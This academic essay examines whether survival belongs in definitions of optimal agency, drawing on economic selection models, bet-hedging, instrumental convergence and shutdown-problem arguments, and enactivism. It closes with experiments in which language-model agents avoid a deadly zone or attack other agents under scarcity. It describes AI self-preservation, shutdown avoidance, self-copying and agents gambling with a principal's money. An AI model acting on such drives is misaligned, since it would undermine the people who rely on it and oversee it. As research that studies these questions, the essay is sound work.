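Investors might refuse to back an owner who pays out half as much as possible. Dutta and Radner reply that firms differ in productivity, and the least productive firm to find backing sets the return that investors can demand. A more productive firm can match that return without maximising profit and keep the difference as a reserve. If every new group of firms includes some that do this, profit maximisers eventually make up a negligible share of existing firms, even though new ones keep arriving.

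Friedman's conclusion holds in the model if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because no investor would then back an owner who didn't maximise profit. Dutta and Radner also mention takeovers, though they leave them out of the model. A firm that hoards cash is an attractive target, so the threat of a takeover might force some cautious owners to pay out more.

The failed owner does not seem irrational. Like the agent that takes the risky job, the owner knew the odds, and the investors got $183 million in value instead of the $89 million they would have got under the cautious policy.

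### Accurate traders and patient traders

Economists have similarly argued that markets shift wealth from investors with false beliefs to investors with accurate ones. In this argument, an investor "survives" if their share of total wealth doesn't shrink to zero, so an investor who fails to survive may still be alive and well.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, find that the argument works in complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible future event, provided the traders are otherwise alike. Suppose two traders with equal wealth bet against each other on the 60% coin, and one knows the true odds while the other thinks the coin is fair. If both value wealth logarithmically, each toss multiplies the ratio of their wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result. That is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for heads and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for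 tails, the same factors as in Kelly's bet. The accurate trader's relative wealth therefore grows by about 2% per toss, and after 100 tosses that trader typically holds 88% of the total.

But survival in these markets depends on discount factors as well as beliefs. If the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.96 and the mistaken trader has 0.99, the mistaken trader saves more and gains about 3% per toss in relative wealth, which outweighs the 2% lost through false beliefs. In the long run, the mistaken trader owns nearly everything. Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

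Massari's (2013) *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* gives a counterexample to one of the theorems that stated a sufficient condition for a trader to vanish. Blume and Easley later showed that conditions this line of work had found necessary for survival are not sufficient.

In incomplete markets, accurate beliefs may not help traders survive, even when everyone is equally patient. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) describe a market where over-optimistic traders push up the price of an asset. Traders with accurate beliefs sensibly respond by consuming more now and saving less, and their low savings eventually drive them out of the market.

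### When everyone makes the same choice

The owner in Dutta and Radner's model fails while pursuing something other than survival. In *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015), agents maximise their chance of survival and still die out. Kuhle compares them to passengers choosing between a well-maintained ferry and a leaking one. Every rational passenger boards the good ferry, while irrational passengers may be on either. If the good ferry sinks, all the rational passengers drown.

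In each round of Kuhle's model, agents choose A or B. A is the right choice with probability P, which is more than half, and everyone who chose wrongly dies. Rational agents always choose A, so either they all survive t rounds, with probability Pᵗ, or they all die. Agents of other types choose A with some fixed probability, independently of each other. Kuhle proves that the rational agents eventually die out with probability 1, while some members of every randomising type survive to any given date.

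Suppose the probability P that A is the right choice in each round is 0.9. A rational agent, which always chooses A, has a 12% chance of surviving 20 rounds, and an agent that randomises, choosing A with probability 0.9, has a 2% chance. But if B is right in two of the 20 rounds, which is the average number, no rational agents survive, while about 1,500 out of a million randomisers do.

This result relies on an infinite population. Agents don't reproduce in the basic model, so a million of these randomisers would typically be gone after a little over 40 rounds. Randomising benefits the type, but only because its members fail at different times. It lowers each agent's own chance of survival in every round, so an agent that wants to survive has no reason to randomise.

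Biologists call this kind of strategy bet-hedging. One example is desert plants whose seeds don't all germinate in the same year. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed remains one seed. (This ignores the fact that real dormant seeds sometimes die.) If a fraction g of the seeds germinates, the number of seeds is multiplied by 1 + 3g in a good year and by 1 − g in a bad one.

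The average of these two factors, 1 + 3g and 1 − g, is 1 + g, which is highest when every seed germinates. But a plant type whose seeds all germinate goes extinct in its first bad year, so its chance of lasting ten years is 1 in 1,024. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, the square root of (1 + 3g)(1 − g), which is highest at g = 1/3. The type then grows by about 15% a year and typically has 4.2 times as many seeds after ten years. This is the same calculation as Kelly's, with seeds in place of money.

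Hedging works because the same weather affects every seed. If each seed's good and bad years were independent of the others', a large population that always germinated would double every year and soon outnumber one that hedged. How well a policy does can therefore depend on whether its copies share their risks, even if the risk to each copy stays the same.

An individual seed either germinates or waits, so it does not hedge. Germinating produces two offspring on average, while waiting leaves one seed. A seed that never germinated would last longest, but a type made up of such seeds would never increase in number. In this example, a genetic tendency to germinate about a third of the time persists through many short-lived plants. A genetic tendency can also persist through an organism's relatives rather than its own descendants. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies and typically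 has no offspring, but the genes behind this behaviour survive through the queen's offspring. Anyone who uses natural selection to define good agency has to choose between the survival of the organism, the lineage and the gene, because each can favour different behaviour.

### Agents that must stop when their budget runs out

Jarne Ornia and colleagues use the term "survival bandit" for their model of an agent that must stop when its budget runs out. ("Bandit" is the standard name for a problem of repeated choice between uncertain options, after slot machines.) The agent knows the odds and wants the largest total reward over a fixed number of rounds. An action's value has two parts:

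value = expected reward now, with losses capped at the budget + expected value of the remaining rounds, counting only cases where the agent can continue

The first part encourages gambling, because the agent never pays for losses beyond its budget. The second encourages caution, because the agent earns nothing more once it has stopped.

How an agent weighs reward against survival depends on its budget and on how much time is left. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget ignores the risk of ruin and takes the action with the highest expected reward. They also give sufficient conditions for an agent with a small budget to choose the action most likely to keep it going, and argue informally that these conditions tend to hold when the horizon is long. Near the end, an agent with a small budget may instead choose the action with the largest possible gains, however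 large the possible losses.

One of their examples is a game that starts with $1. In each round, the player can take a safe $1 or toss a golden coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. With one round left, the golden coin leaves the player with $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50, while the safe dollar guarantees a total of $2. With three rounds left, starting with the golden coin is worth $6.88, and starting with the safe dollar is worth $6.50. With ten rounds left, the safe dollar is worth more, at $11 compared with $10.

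The firm in Dutta and Radner's model becomes more cautious as its capital runs low, and near zero it chooses projects as if it cared only about survival. Part of the difference is that the firm has no fixed end date. Its capital also changes continuously, so it can't jump below zero, and the owner can't leave a large loss to somebody else.

Suppose the player in the golden coin game is an AI agent acting for a principal, the person or company that gave it the task, and the principal is liable for any debt. Three safe rounds would leave the principal with $4. The agent prefers a plan that it values at $6.88 but that leaves the principal with $1.25 on average.

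Larger penalties may not solve the problem. An agent with $1 and one round left compares $5.50 with $2 whether the golden coin can lose $10 or $10,000, because it can lose only the $1 it has. Raising the safe payment above $4.50 would work. In general, Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a principal can steer the agent away from a bad outcome by rewarding other outcomes, if some alternative action shares no outcomes with the dangerous one. Without such an action, they can't guarantee that suitable rewards exist.

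The principal may also care about a longer period than the agent plans for. In one example, an AI assistant has an impatient user, and the optimal policy includes a risky answer until the planning horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. An agent with a shorter horizon would keep taking risks that the principal would reject.

The main empirical results are numerical solutions of three small problems, and they match the pattern the theorems predict. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the golden coin game to five language models. All five took the safe dollar in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash took the safe dollar again. The three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) chose the golden coin, but switched to the safe dollar when told to answer quickly.

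Jarne Ornia and colleagues claim no statistical significance for this test, and its instructions were ambiguous. The models were told that play stops when the money runs out, but not whether the player still owes the rest of a $10 loss. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash described a loss as leaving them at −$9, and if that debt counts, the safe dollar is the right choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in the ten-round game but ignored the cap on losses, so it calculated the golden coin's expected gain as $4.50 instead of $9. These few answers are weak evidence that language models adjust their caution as the theory predicts.

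### What persistence is evidence of

Even very long survival may be due to luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs continued the game, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have survived by chance alone, and nobody can judge whether it did without knowing how many firms started and what risks they took.

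When survival does depend on behaviour, the behaviour that helps can vary with the environment. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025) compares ways of interpreting news and finds that people who tend towards extreme beliefs have an advantage when uncertainty is low, and those with milder beliefs when it is high. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), the fate of less rational traders depends on how they and more rational traders affect each other, and on differences in the frictions the two groups face. Blume and Easley also describe a model in which inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because prices, and therefore profits, depend on which firms currently hold the capital.

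Selection models can predict which types of agent will be common after a long time, given the risks, the mix of competitors and the way success leads to growth. Calling the types that disappear irrational requires the further premise that these agents were trying to last or ought to have been.

We can separate the two questions by holding an agent's goal fixed and asking whether it could have pursued that goal better. The trader who thinks the 60% coin is fair could have done better by its own standards if it had known the true odds, so its losses come from a real mistake. The accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.96 also loses nearly everything to a more patient rival, but it gets the earlier consumption it preferred. Both traders lose wealth in the same way, so we can't tell from the loss alone whether a trader made a mistake or preferred to consume earlier.

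## Philosophical arguments for and against defining optimality by survival

The best-known reason for thinking that agents ought to try to last is that almost every other aim depends on it.

### Survival as a means to almost any goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves from harm, unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made this part of his thesis of instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is dead. In a slightly simplified form of the version that Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the argument is:

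1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it survives.
2. Therefore, for a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is likely to try to survive.

If this is right, a survival clause seems redundant, because any agent that pursues its goals well will already look after itself.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent achieve its ends. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Whether an agent should pursue something useful depends on the time and resources required, the risks and the alternatives. The coffee robot would last longer if it spent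 an hour checking its wiring before each trip, but it would deliver very little coffee.

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that agents may have several goals. A robot might want both to fetch coffee and to respect people's wishes, and the second goal could give it a reason to let someone switch it off. Survival would then help with one goal and hinder the other. To predict what the robot will do, we need to know all its goals and how much weight each has, but the argument was supposed to work without that information.

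Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions the premise, which relies on the idea that survival "promotes" a goal. Philosophers disagree about what promoting a goal is. Some hold that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more probable, and others that the action has to fit the goal in some way. Sharadin argues that neither view supports the dangerous kind of convergence that worries Bostrom.

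### Random desires and Russian roulette

Gallow also tests the thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and represents those desires by giving each possible world a random number for how much she would like it. Each number is drawn independently, with the same average for every world and a symmetric spread around that average.

Under these conditions, if Sia has two options with different consequences, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This holds even if the options are living and dying, since she may like or dislike a world in which she dies as much as any other. With more than two options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. This tendency doesn't clearly favour survival either, because the future may be more predictable without a novel and disruptive agent in it.

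Gallow finds a bias towards choices that lead to further choices. Suppose Sia can switch herself off now, or carry on and later pick one of nine outcomes, each of which she can bring about with certainty. She switches herself off only if she prefers being off to all nine outcomes. If the values she assigns to all ten options come from the same distribution, the chance of this is one in ten.

This looks like a bias towards survival, but Gallow shows that it can also work the other way. At each stage of his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Suppose there are at most ten rounds, and she commits herself in advance to one of the eleven possible plans, with each plan equally likely. Ten of the eleven plans begin with a pull of the trigger, and her overall chance of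 dying is about 53%. (In Gallow's model, the riskier plans would be somewhat less likely than the others, because they leave more to chance.)

His results depend heavily on how he draws Sia's desires. An agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds equally if they differ only in the weather. Sia's desires have no such pattern, and neither people nor the designers of machines usually have goals like hers. Gallow could reply that he is following his opponents' own assumption, since they say that we should assume nothing about a superintelligence's goals. That seems a fair answer to Bostrom, but we can't learn much from it about agents whose goals we partly know.

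### What a survivor can do that a destroyed agent cannot

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He considers how an agent can affect the probability of each possible outcome. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so the rest of the world determines those probabilities. A surviving agent could normally produce the same probabilities by doing nothing, and it can usually produce others too.

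Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% if the agent is destroyed. If it survives, it can leave these probabilities unchanged or move ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that values A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 1 has an expected value of 0.35 if it is destroyed. If it survives, it can move ten points from A to C and raise this to 0.45. An agent with the opposite preferences also gains 0.1, by moving ten points from C to A. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another does better by surviving. The first agent would accept up to a 22% chance that trying to survive guarantees A, its worst outcome.

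Tarsney proves that, in cases like this one, an agent with randomly drawn goals will almost certainly choose to survive. In a weaker case, survival gives the agent every option that destruction would, plus others that are useful only for some goals. An agent with randomly drawn goals is then more likely to choose survival than destruction, but it isn't certain to. For instance, if the agent's destruction made A certain, an agent that wanted A above everything else would gain nothing by surviving.

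Much of Tarsney's disagreement with Gallow is about whether an agent may care about its own death. Tarsney treats a dead agent and an idle one as facing the same outcomes. Gallow treats a world where the agent is dead as different from one where it is idle, and lets the agent prefer either. Tarsney's approach fits agents that care only about results in the outside world, which probably include most machines with a task.

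He also acknowledges that his argument is somewhat idealised, because an idle agent uses electricity and may provoke its rivals, so doing nothing isn't quite the same as being absent. He notes that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, in which case his results may not rank the options. The results are more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of near-absolute power.

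Even if Omohundro and Bostrom are right about instrumental convergence, it doesn't support including survival in the definition of optimality. The requirement changes nothing when survival serves the agent's goal, and it penalises the agent for pursuing its goal well when survival doesn't. Legg and Hutter posed the same dilemma, "superfluous or wrong", for limits on computing resources.

### Agents as self-maintaining systems

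These arguments all start with an agent that already has goals. Another tradition asks how anything comes to have goals of its own, and its answer is that a living thing has to work to stay alive. As an argument about optimality, it might go like this:

1. An agent can succeed or fail by its own standards, and not only by those of a designer or an observer.
2. Only a system that has to keep itself in existence by its own activity has standards of its own.
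3. Therefore, only self-maintaining systems are agents, and the longer they maintain themselves, the better they are as agents.

The philosopher Hans Jonas laid much of the groundwork for these arguments in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). An organism has to keep replacing its own material to continue existing, whereas a stone can exist without doing anything. Jonas concluded that an organism's existence is its own achievement and matters to it, unlike a stone's.

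In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made this idea more precise with their concept of autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components and the boundary that holds them together. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough to react.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, an enactivist philosopher of mind, argued in 2005 that autopoiesis, or self-production, alone provides little basis for judging how well an organism is doing. A system either produces itself or doesn't, so everything short of death counts as equally good. He therefore added adaptivity, the ability to detect a drift towards the limits of survival and counter it. By this standard, a bacterium that swims towards sugar can do better or worse while it is still alive, and sugar is good for it because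 of how its metabolism works.

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde defined agency by three conditions. An agent must keep itself distinct from its surroundings through its own activity, be the source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by norms that its own organisation creates. Froese and Ziemke applied similar conditions to artificial intelligence the same year. They argued that giving a program a body and sensors isn't enough, because its goals still come from the designer. For example, a robot may return to its charger when a number in its memory falls below 10, but its designer could have linked that number to any other action. A cell's need for energy is not arbitrary in this way, because the cell would stop existing without it.

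The free-energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, reaches a similar conclusion from probability theory. An organism can exist only in a narrow range of conditions, so one that has persisted must have spent most of its time in conditions typical of its kind. Friston defines the surprise of an observation o as −ln p(o), where p(o) is its probability under the organism's model of its world, so less probable observations are more surprising. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise that is easier for the organism to evaluate. By keeping its free energy low, a fish stays in the water, where its model leads it to expect to be. The norm again comes from persistence, since a good state is one that this kind of organism usually has to be in.

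Critics responded with the dark-room problem. If organisms want to avoid surprises, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that most animals would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising, because their models lead them to expect food, light and movement. Suppose an animal expects to be well fed 95% of the time and hungry 5% of the time. The surprise of being hungry is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and the surprise of being well fed is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. In the dark room, the animal would soon be hungry all the time, so its average surprise would be about 3.0. If going out to find food keeps it well fed 80% of the time, its average surprise falls to about 0.64, so it should leave.

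This answers the objection for ordinary animals, but the animal's expectations now serve the role that goals serve in other theories. An agent could also have expectations that lead to self-destruction. If its model gives a high probability to its falling into a fire, it will be least surprised in the fire. Friston could reply that such an organism wouldn't have lasted long enough for anyone to study it. That is true, but it concerns which organisms we find and doesn't show that the agent is pursuing its expectations badly.

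An agent may have to maintain itself to be an agent at all, but it doesn't follow that longer persistence means better agency. A company has to pay its bills to stay in business, but we don't judge companies only by how long they last. A tortoise may live three times as long as an elephant without being a better agent.

Di Paolo and others have extended the account from metabolism to habits and ways of life, which also keep themselves going through activity. This makes the account more plausible for people but weakens its link to survival. Someone who has lived as a pacifist may prefer to be killed rather than fight. Keeping to that way of life then means dying, so defenders of the theory need a further reason to put the body first.

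Under the enactive account, it is a serious question whether today's AI systems have goals of their own. If they don't, and the account is right, they aren't agents in this sense, whether or not they would try to survive. People who build and use these systems would still need to know which ones choose their actions well, which the standard definitions of optimality are meant to measure.

### Intelligence as a tool for survival

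One could also grant that machines are agents and argue that intelligence is by nature a means of staying alive. Nervous systems evolved because they helped animals survive, so one might infer that survival is the purpose of intelligence, and that an agent that uses its intelligence to destroy itself is using it badly. Chen cites a related view from the psychologist Robert Sternberg, that all intelligent behaviour contributes in some way to biological adaptation.

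Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, build a model of artificial general intelligence on this idea. They describe human intelligence as a system that solves the fundamental problems of survival and reproduction. They propose "survival energy" as a universal measure for comparing activities and want artificial agents to minimise existential risks, meaning threats to the existence of the agents themselves or of the society they live in.

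Their mathematics treats survival more modestly. An agent has a list of needs. Each need has a long-term priority, x, and a current level of dissatisfaction, y. The basic reward for an action is the fall in dissatisfaction, weighted by priority and added up over all the needs. (Separate terms cover predictability and the use of energy.) Suppose survival has a priority of 0.9 and novelty has a priority of 0.3. Hiding in a hole lowers the agent's dissatisfaction about survival by 0.1 but raises its dissatisfaction about novelty by 0.4. The reward is

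0.9 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.03

so the agent learns not to hide, although hiding makes it safer. Kolonin and Krykov say themselves that survival is only one of the basic needs, and they also adopt a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex conditions with limited resources. Someone could set the priority of survival so high that nothing else mattered, but that would be a choice about what the agent should want.

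In their experiment, an agent with four needs learned to play ping-pong against a wall. The needs were to hit the ball, to avoid missing it, to find novelty and to have its expectations met. The agent learned reliably when hitting the ball mattered more than avoiding misses. When the two mattered equally, it learned more slowly, and under some conditions not at all, because punishment discouraged it from trying new strategies. A missed ball isn't death, so the experiment doesn't test the link with survival. At most, it hints that an agent that gives too much weight to avoiding losses may not become very capable.

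Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take the opposing view. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They accept that survival requires intelligence, but only because it is a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing world. A sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could also require intelligence. They also say that an uncaring program that only followed instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. François Chollet's 2019 definition, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, doesn't require survival either.

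In Ma and Narayanan's example, a digital agent has to earn a certain amount of money online within a fixed time, and they assume that its computing and energy cost essentially nothing. This makes things rather easy for the agent, since a real program that has to pay for its server faces something quite like hunger. They also say that a computer's physical form doesn't influence its computations, which is true of an ideal computer but not of one that overheats. These points show that survival can matter to a digital agent, but not that it has to be the agent's purpose.

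The inference from origin to purpose is also weak. Feathers probably first evolved for warmth or display, yet nobody thinks birds misuse them by flying. If we did judge an ability by the process that produced it, we would have to hold AI systems to a different standard from animals, because developers mostly train them to predict text and complete tasks. By that standard, an AI system that abandoned its task to save itself would be misusing its intelligence.

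### Goals that end the agent

Bostrom's other thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* suggests that survival doesn't belong in the definition. It says, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects it to David Hume, who held that reason serves our passions and can't tell us which ones to have. Applied to survival, the argument is:

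1. An agent can be highly intelligent whatever its final goal is.
2. Some final goals require the agent's own destruction.
3. Therefore, a highly intelligent agent may destroy itself without making any mistake, and a definition that marks it down for this is judging its goal.

Gallow gives the extreme case of a Sia whose only goal is to commit suicide and who can do so immediately. Trying to stay alive would be irrational for her.

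In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of Bostrom's claim. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as theoretical ideals such as AIXI and as physically possible machines. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) offers counterexamples, but they depend on the agent's environment and apply only to a strong form of the thesis. The argument about survival can rely on the weak form, because it requires only one possible agent that is both brilliant and self-destructive.

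Someone who defines intelligence by survival could accept that an agent can be effective without lasting long, but refuse to call it intelligent. Bostrom's thesis can't refute this position because it defines intelligence as skill in pursuing goals. The dispute is therefore partly about what a word should mean, and Carnap's test of fruitfulness seems more useful here than a proof. If "intelligent" meant both effective and long-lasting, we would need another word for agents that are only effective, because they could do great good or harm before they ended.

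Human cases point the same way. A parent who pushes a child out of the path of a car, knowing that the car will hit the parent instead, hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume says that it isn't contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin in order to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort. In his view, a choice is unreasonable only if it rests on a mistake, such as a false belief or an unsuitable means. His essay "Of Suicide", which appeared after his death, argues that ending one's life need not violate any duty to God, to other people or to oneself. (None of this means that most suicides are well reasoned. Illness and despair can badly distort what people believe about their future, and Hume's principle counts that as a mistake.)

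Immanuel Kant disagreed with Hume about suicide. He thought that people who kill themselves to escape suffering destroy a moral agent and treat themselves as a mere means. But he also thought that survival had to give way to some other demands, which limits how far his argument supports making survival part of rational agency. He held that a person should be willing to die rather than give false testimony against an innocent man, and he left open whether it was wrong to go to certain death to save one's country.

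Machines provide simpler examples of survival conflicting with a mission. The Cassini spacecraft reached Saturn in 2004 and studied the planet and its moons for 13 years. By 2017 it was nearly out of fuel, and its controllers worried that once they could no longer steer it, it might crash into Enceladus or Titan, moons that may be able to support life, and contaminate them with microbes from Earth. Although Cassini would have lasted longer in orbit, they sent it into Saturn's atmosphere, where it took measurements and transmitted them until shortly before it burned up.

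A defender of the survival criterion could say that Cassini was only a tool, and that the real agent was the team on Earth, which survived. That may be true of Cassini, but the reply doesn't cover a future probe that plans its own route and chooses to destroy itself for the same reasons. It's hard to see why the probe's choice should count as a failure if the same choice would be excellent when made by people.

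### What has to survive

With animals, it is usually easy to tell whether the same agent has survived, because the body, memories and aims all end together. When software is copied, paused or rewritten, some of these can continue without the others. The table compares three possible requirements for survival.

| Event | The same process keeps running | Identical code still exists | Something still pursues the same goal |
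|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pauses the agent for a year, then restarts it | no | yes | yes |
| Its computer burns, and a backup starts elsewhere | no | yes | yes |
| It improves its code while running and keeps its goal | yes | no | yes |
| Someone replaces its goal while it is running | yes | no | no |
| It builds a better successor with the same goal, then deletes itself | no | no | yes |

No event has the same answer in all three columns. Ring and Orseau's survival agent uses the second requirement. Under the first, a pause would count as death, even if the agent never noticed it.

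The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a human version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons dividing someone's brain and putting each half into a new body, so that two people woke up with the same memories and character. The original person can't be identical to both, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other, so strictly speaking the original person no longer exists. Yet this seems very different from an ordinary death, because the person would have survived if only one half had been transplanted. Parfit concluded that what matters is the continuation of a person's mental life, whether or not it preserves identity.

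If we accept this for software and say that an agent survives as long as any copy does, the score becomes easy to inflate. Suppose each copy has only a 5% chance of surviving a task. A single copy scores 5%, while an agent that makes 100 copies with independent risks scores 99.4%, although no copy is any better at avoiding danger. If they all run in the same building and the danger is a fire there, the score falls back to 5%. Averaging over the copies would remove the incentive to multiply, but it would give a low score to an agent that sensibly sent out many easily made copies and needed only one to return.

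Of the requirements in the table, instrumental convergence supports the last, that something goes on pursuing the goal. An agent that wants paperclips needs a good paperclip maker to exist in the future, but it need not be that maker. Bostrom similarly argues that software agents may have little reason to preserve any particular body if they can easily duplicate themselves. Gallow's model also favours preserving goals. In one of his examples, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change her desires so that she will certainly choose a. If the three possible outcomes are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

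Even this has exceptions. Gallow imagines an agent that wants to press the left button as often as possible. If it pressed the right button once, its only goal from then on would be to press the left one, but if it pressed the left button, it would want to press the right one instead. The agent can best achieve its present goal by letting that goal change. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions agents that might change their goals so that they always keep their contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with them.

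Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless exactly when an agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges the future by its current goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, an agent that lets its goal lapse has made no mistake in its choice of means, and we can't use rationality to show that the goal is the part of the agent that has to survive.

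### Charging for what destruction costs

A middle position avoids many of these problems. A score should charge an agent for its destruction, but only as far as the destruction defeats its goal over the period that matters:

charge = what the goal gains if the agent survives − what it gains if the agent is destroyed

Both amounts include whatever happens after the destruction. If we are judging the agent's decision and not its luck, both should be expected amounts, based on what the agent knew.

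Suppose a robot delivers ten parcels a day and breaks beyond repair at the end of the first day.

| Period that matters | Parcels if it survives | Parcels if it breaks | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Seven days | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Seven days, with an equally good replacement from day 3 | 70 | 60 | 10 |

This approach handles the earlier cases quite well. Russell's robot gets a large penalty if it breaks on the way to the coffee machine, and none if it breaks after delivering the only coffee anyone wanted. Cassini gets no penalty for burning up, and may even get credit for protecting the moons. Copies and successors count only for the work they do, so we can score an agent without first deciding whether its copy is the same agent. The penalty for the robot with a replacement leaves out the price of the new machine, but we can include that by adding the owner's money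 to the list of goals, as Thorstad's point about sets of goals suggests.

The middle position is close to the standard definition of value, and one might object that it only restates it, since both penalize lost reward. But the two can differ in how they value the time after an agent's death. Many standard formulas give the agent 0 for that time, which can make death look better or worse than it is, as the theorems about shifted rewards showed. Under the middle position, the value depends on what actually happens to the goal after the agent is gone. It can be well above 0 if the agent leaves a working factory behind, or well below 0 if the agent was holding back a flood.

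The agent in the risky job is still a difficult case. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected loss from its destruction is smaller than the extra pay, so on the middle position it is doing nothing wrong. Some people will still feel that it is living badly, but they may really be objecting to its impatience. The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was ethically indefensible and came from a weak imagination. Without discounting, the safe job is better over all but short periods. Ramsey's criticism explains the feeling without a survival clause, but it requires us to say, against Hume, that some preferences are mistaken in themselves.

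The choice of period can be abused. An evaluator who stops counting when the test ends won't penalize a robot for wrecking itself in the last minute, even if its owner had planned to use it for years. The period must therefore depend on what people want the agent for, and for a general-purpose machine that may include tasks nobody has thought of yet. As Tarsney argues, when we don't know which goals will matter later, a surviving agent can usually serve more of them than a destroyed one, so survival has some value even after the current task is finished.

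The evaluator also has to identify the agent's goal from something other than its behaviour. If an evaluator sees an agent walk off a cliff and infers that it wanted to, then no agent could ever count as destroying itself by mistake, and Gallow's suicidal Sia would look the same as a clumsy robot. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to know each agent's goal before it reaches the edge.

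## Experiments on whether AI agents put survival before their tasks

An experimenter can know an agent's goal in advance by assigning it. Since 2024, several groups have given language models a task, arranged for it to conflict with the model's survival or continued operation, and recorded which one the model prioritized. Shutdown is milder than destruction, because someone can usually start the model again. These experiments measure how often an agent puts survival first, but they provide less evidence about whether it could survive if it tried.

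### Treasure behind a poison zone

In a 2025 simulation, agents run by eight language models acted in a grid world similar to Sugarscape, a well-known computer model in which simple creatures gather food. Moving used 2 units of energy, and staying put or sending a message used 1. Each energy source gave 50 units, and an agent died if its energy fell below zero. Agents could give energy to others nearby or kill them and take their energy, and those with 150 units could reproduce. The agents received an explanation of these rules but no instruction to stay alive.

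When energy was plentiful, agents shared it and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, attack rates rose above 80% in the strongest models.

In a separate test, an agent had instructions to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. One version had a safe path, and nearly every model reached the treasure every time. In the other, the agent had to cross a poison area where it would "die soon". GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed this version in only 33.3% of runs, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash still completed it in every run. GPT-4o made an average of 11 sideways or backward moves near the poison, compared with about one for GPT-4.1.

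The researchers concluded that larger models pursue goals strongly enough to override self-preservation, and that the overall results are evidence of genuine survival instincts. Both conclusions seem too strong. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the lighter version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet it always finished the task, while GPT-4o usually didn't. The samples also look small, since the treasure and attack rates for individual models are all multiples of one sixth. If each model made six attempts, 33.3% means two successes, and a gap as large as two successes against six would appear by chance about 6% of the time. A drop across all eight models from nearly 48 successes to 32 would be much less likely to appear by chance.

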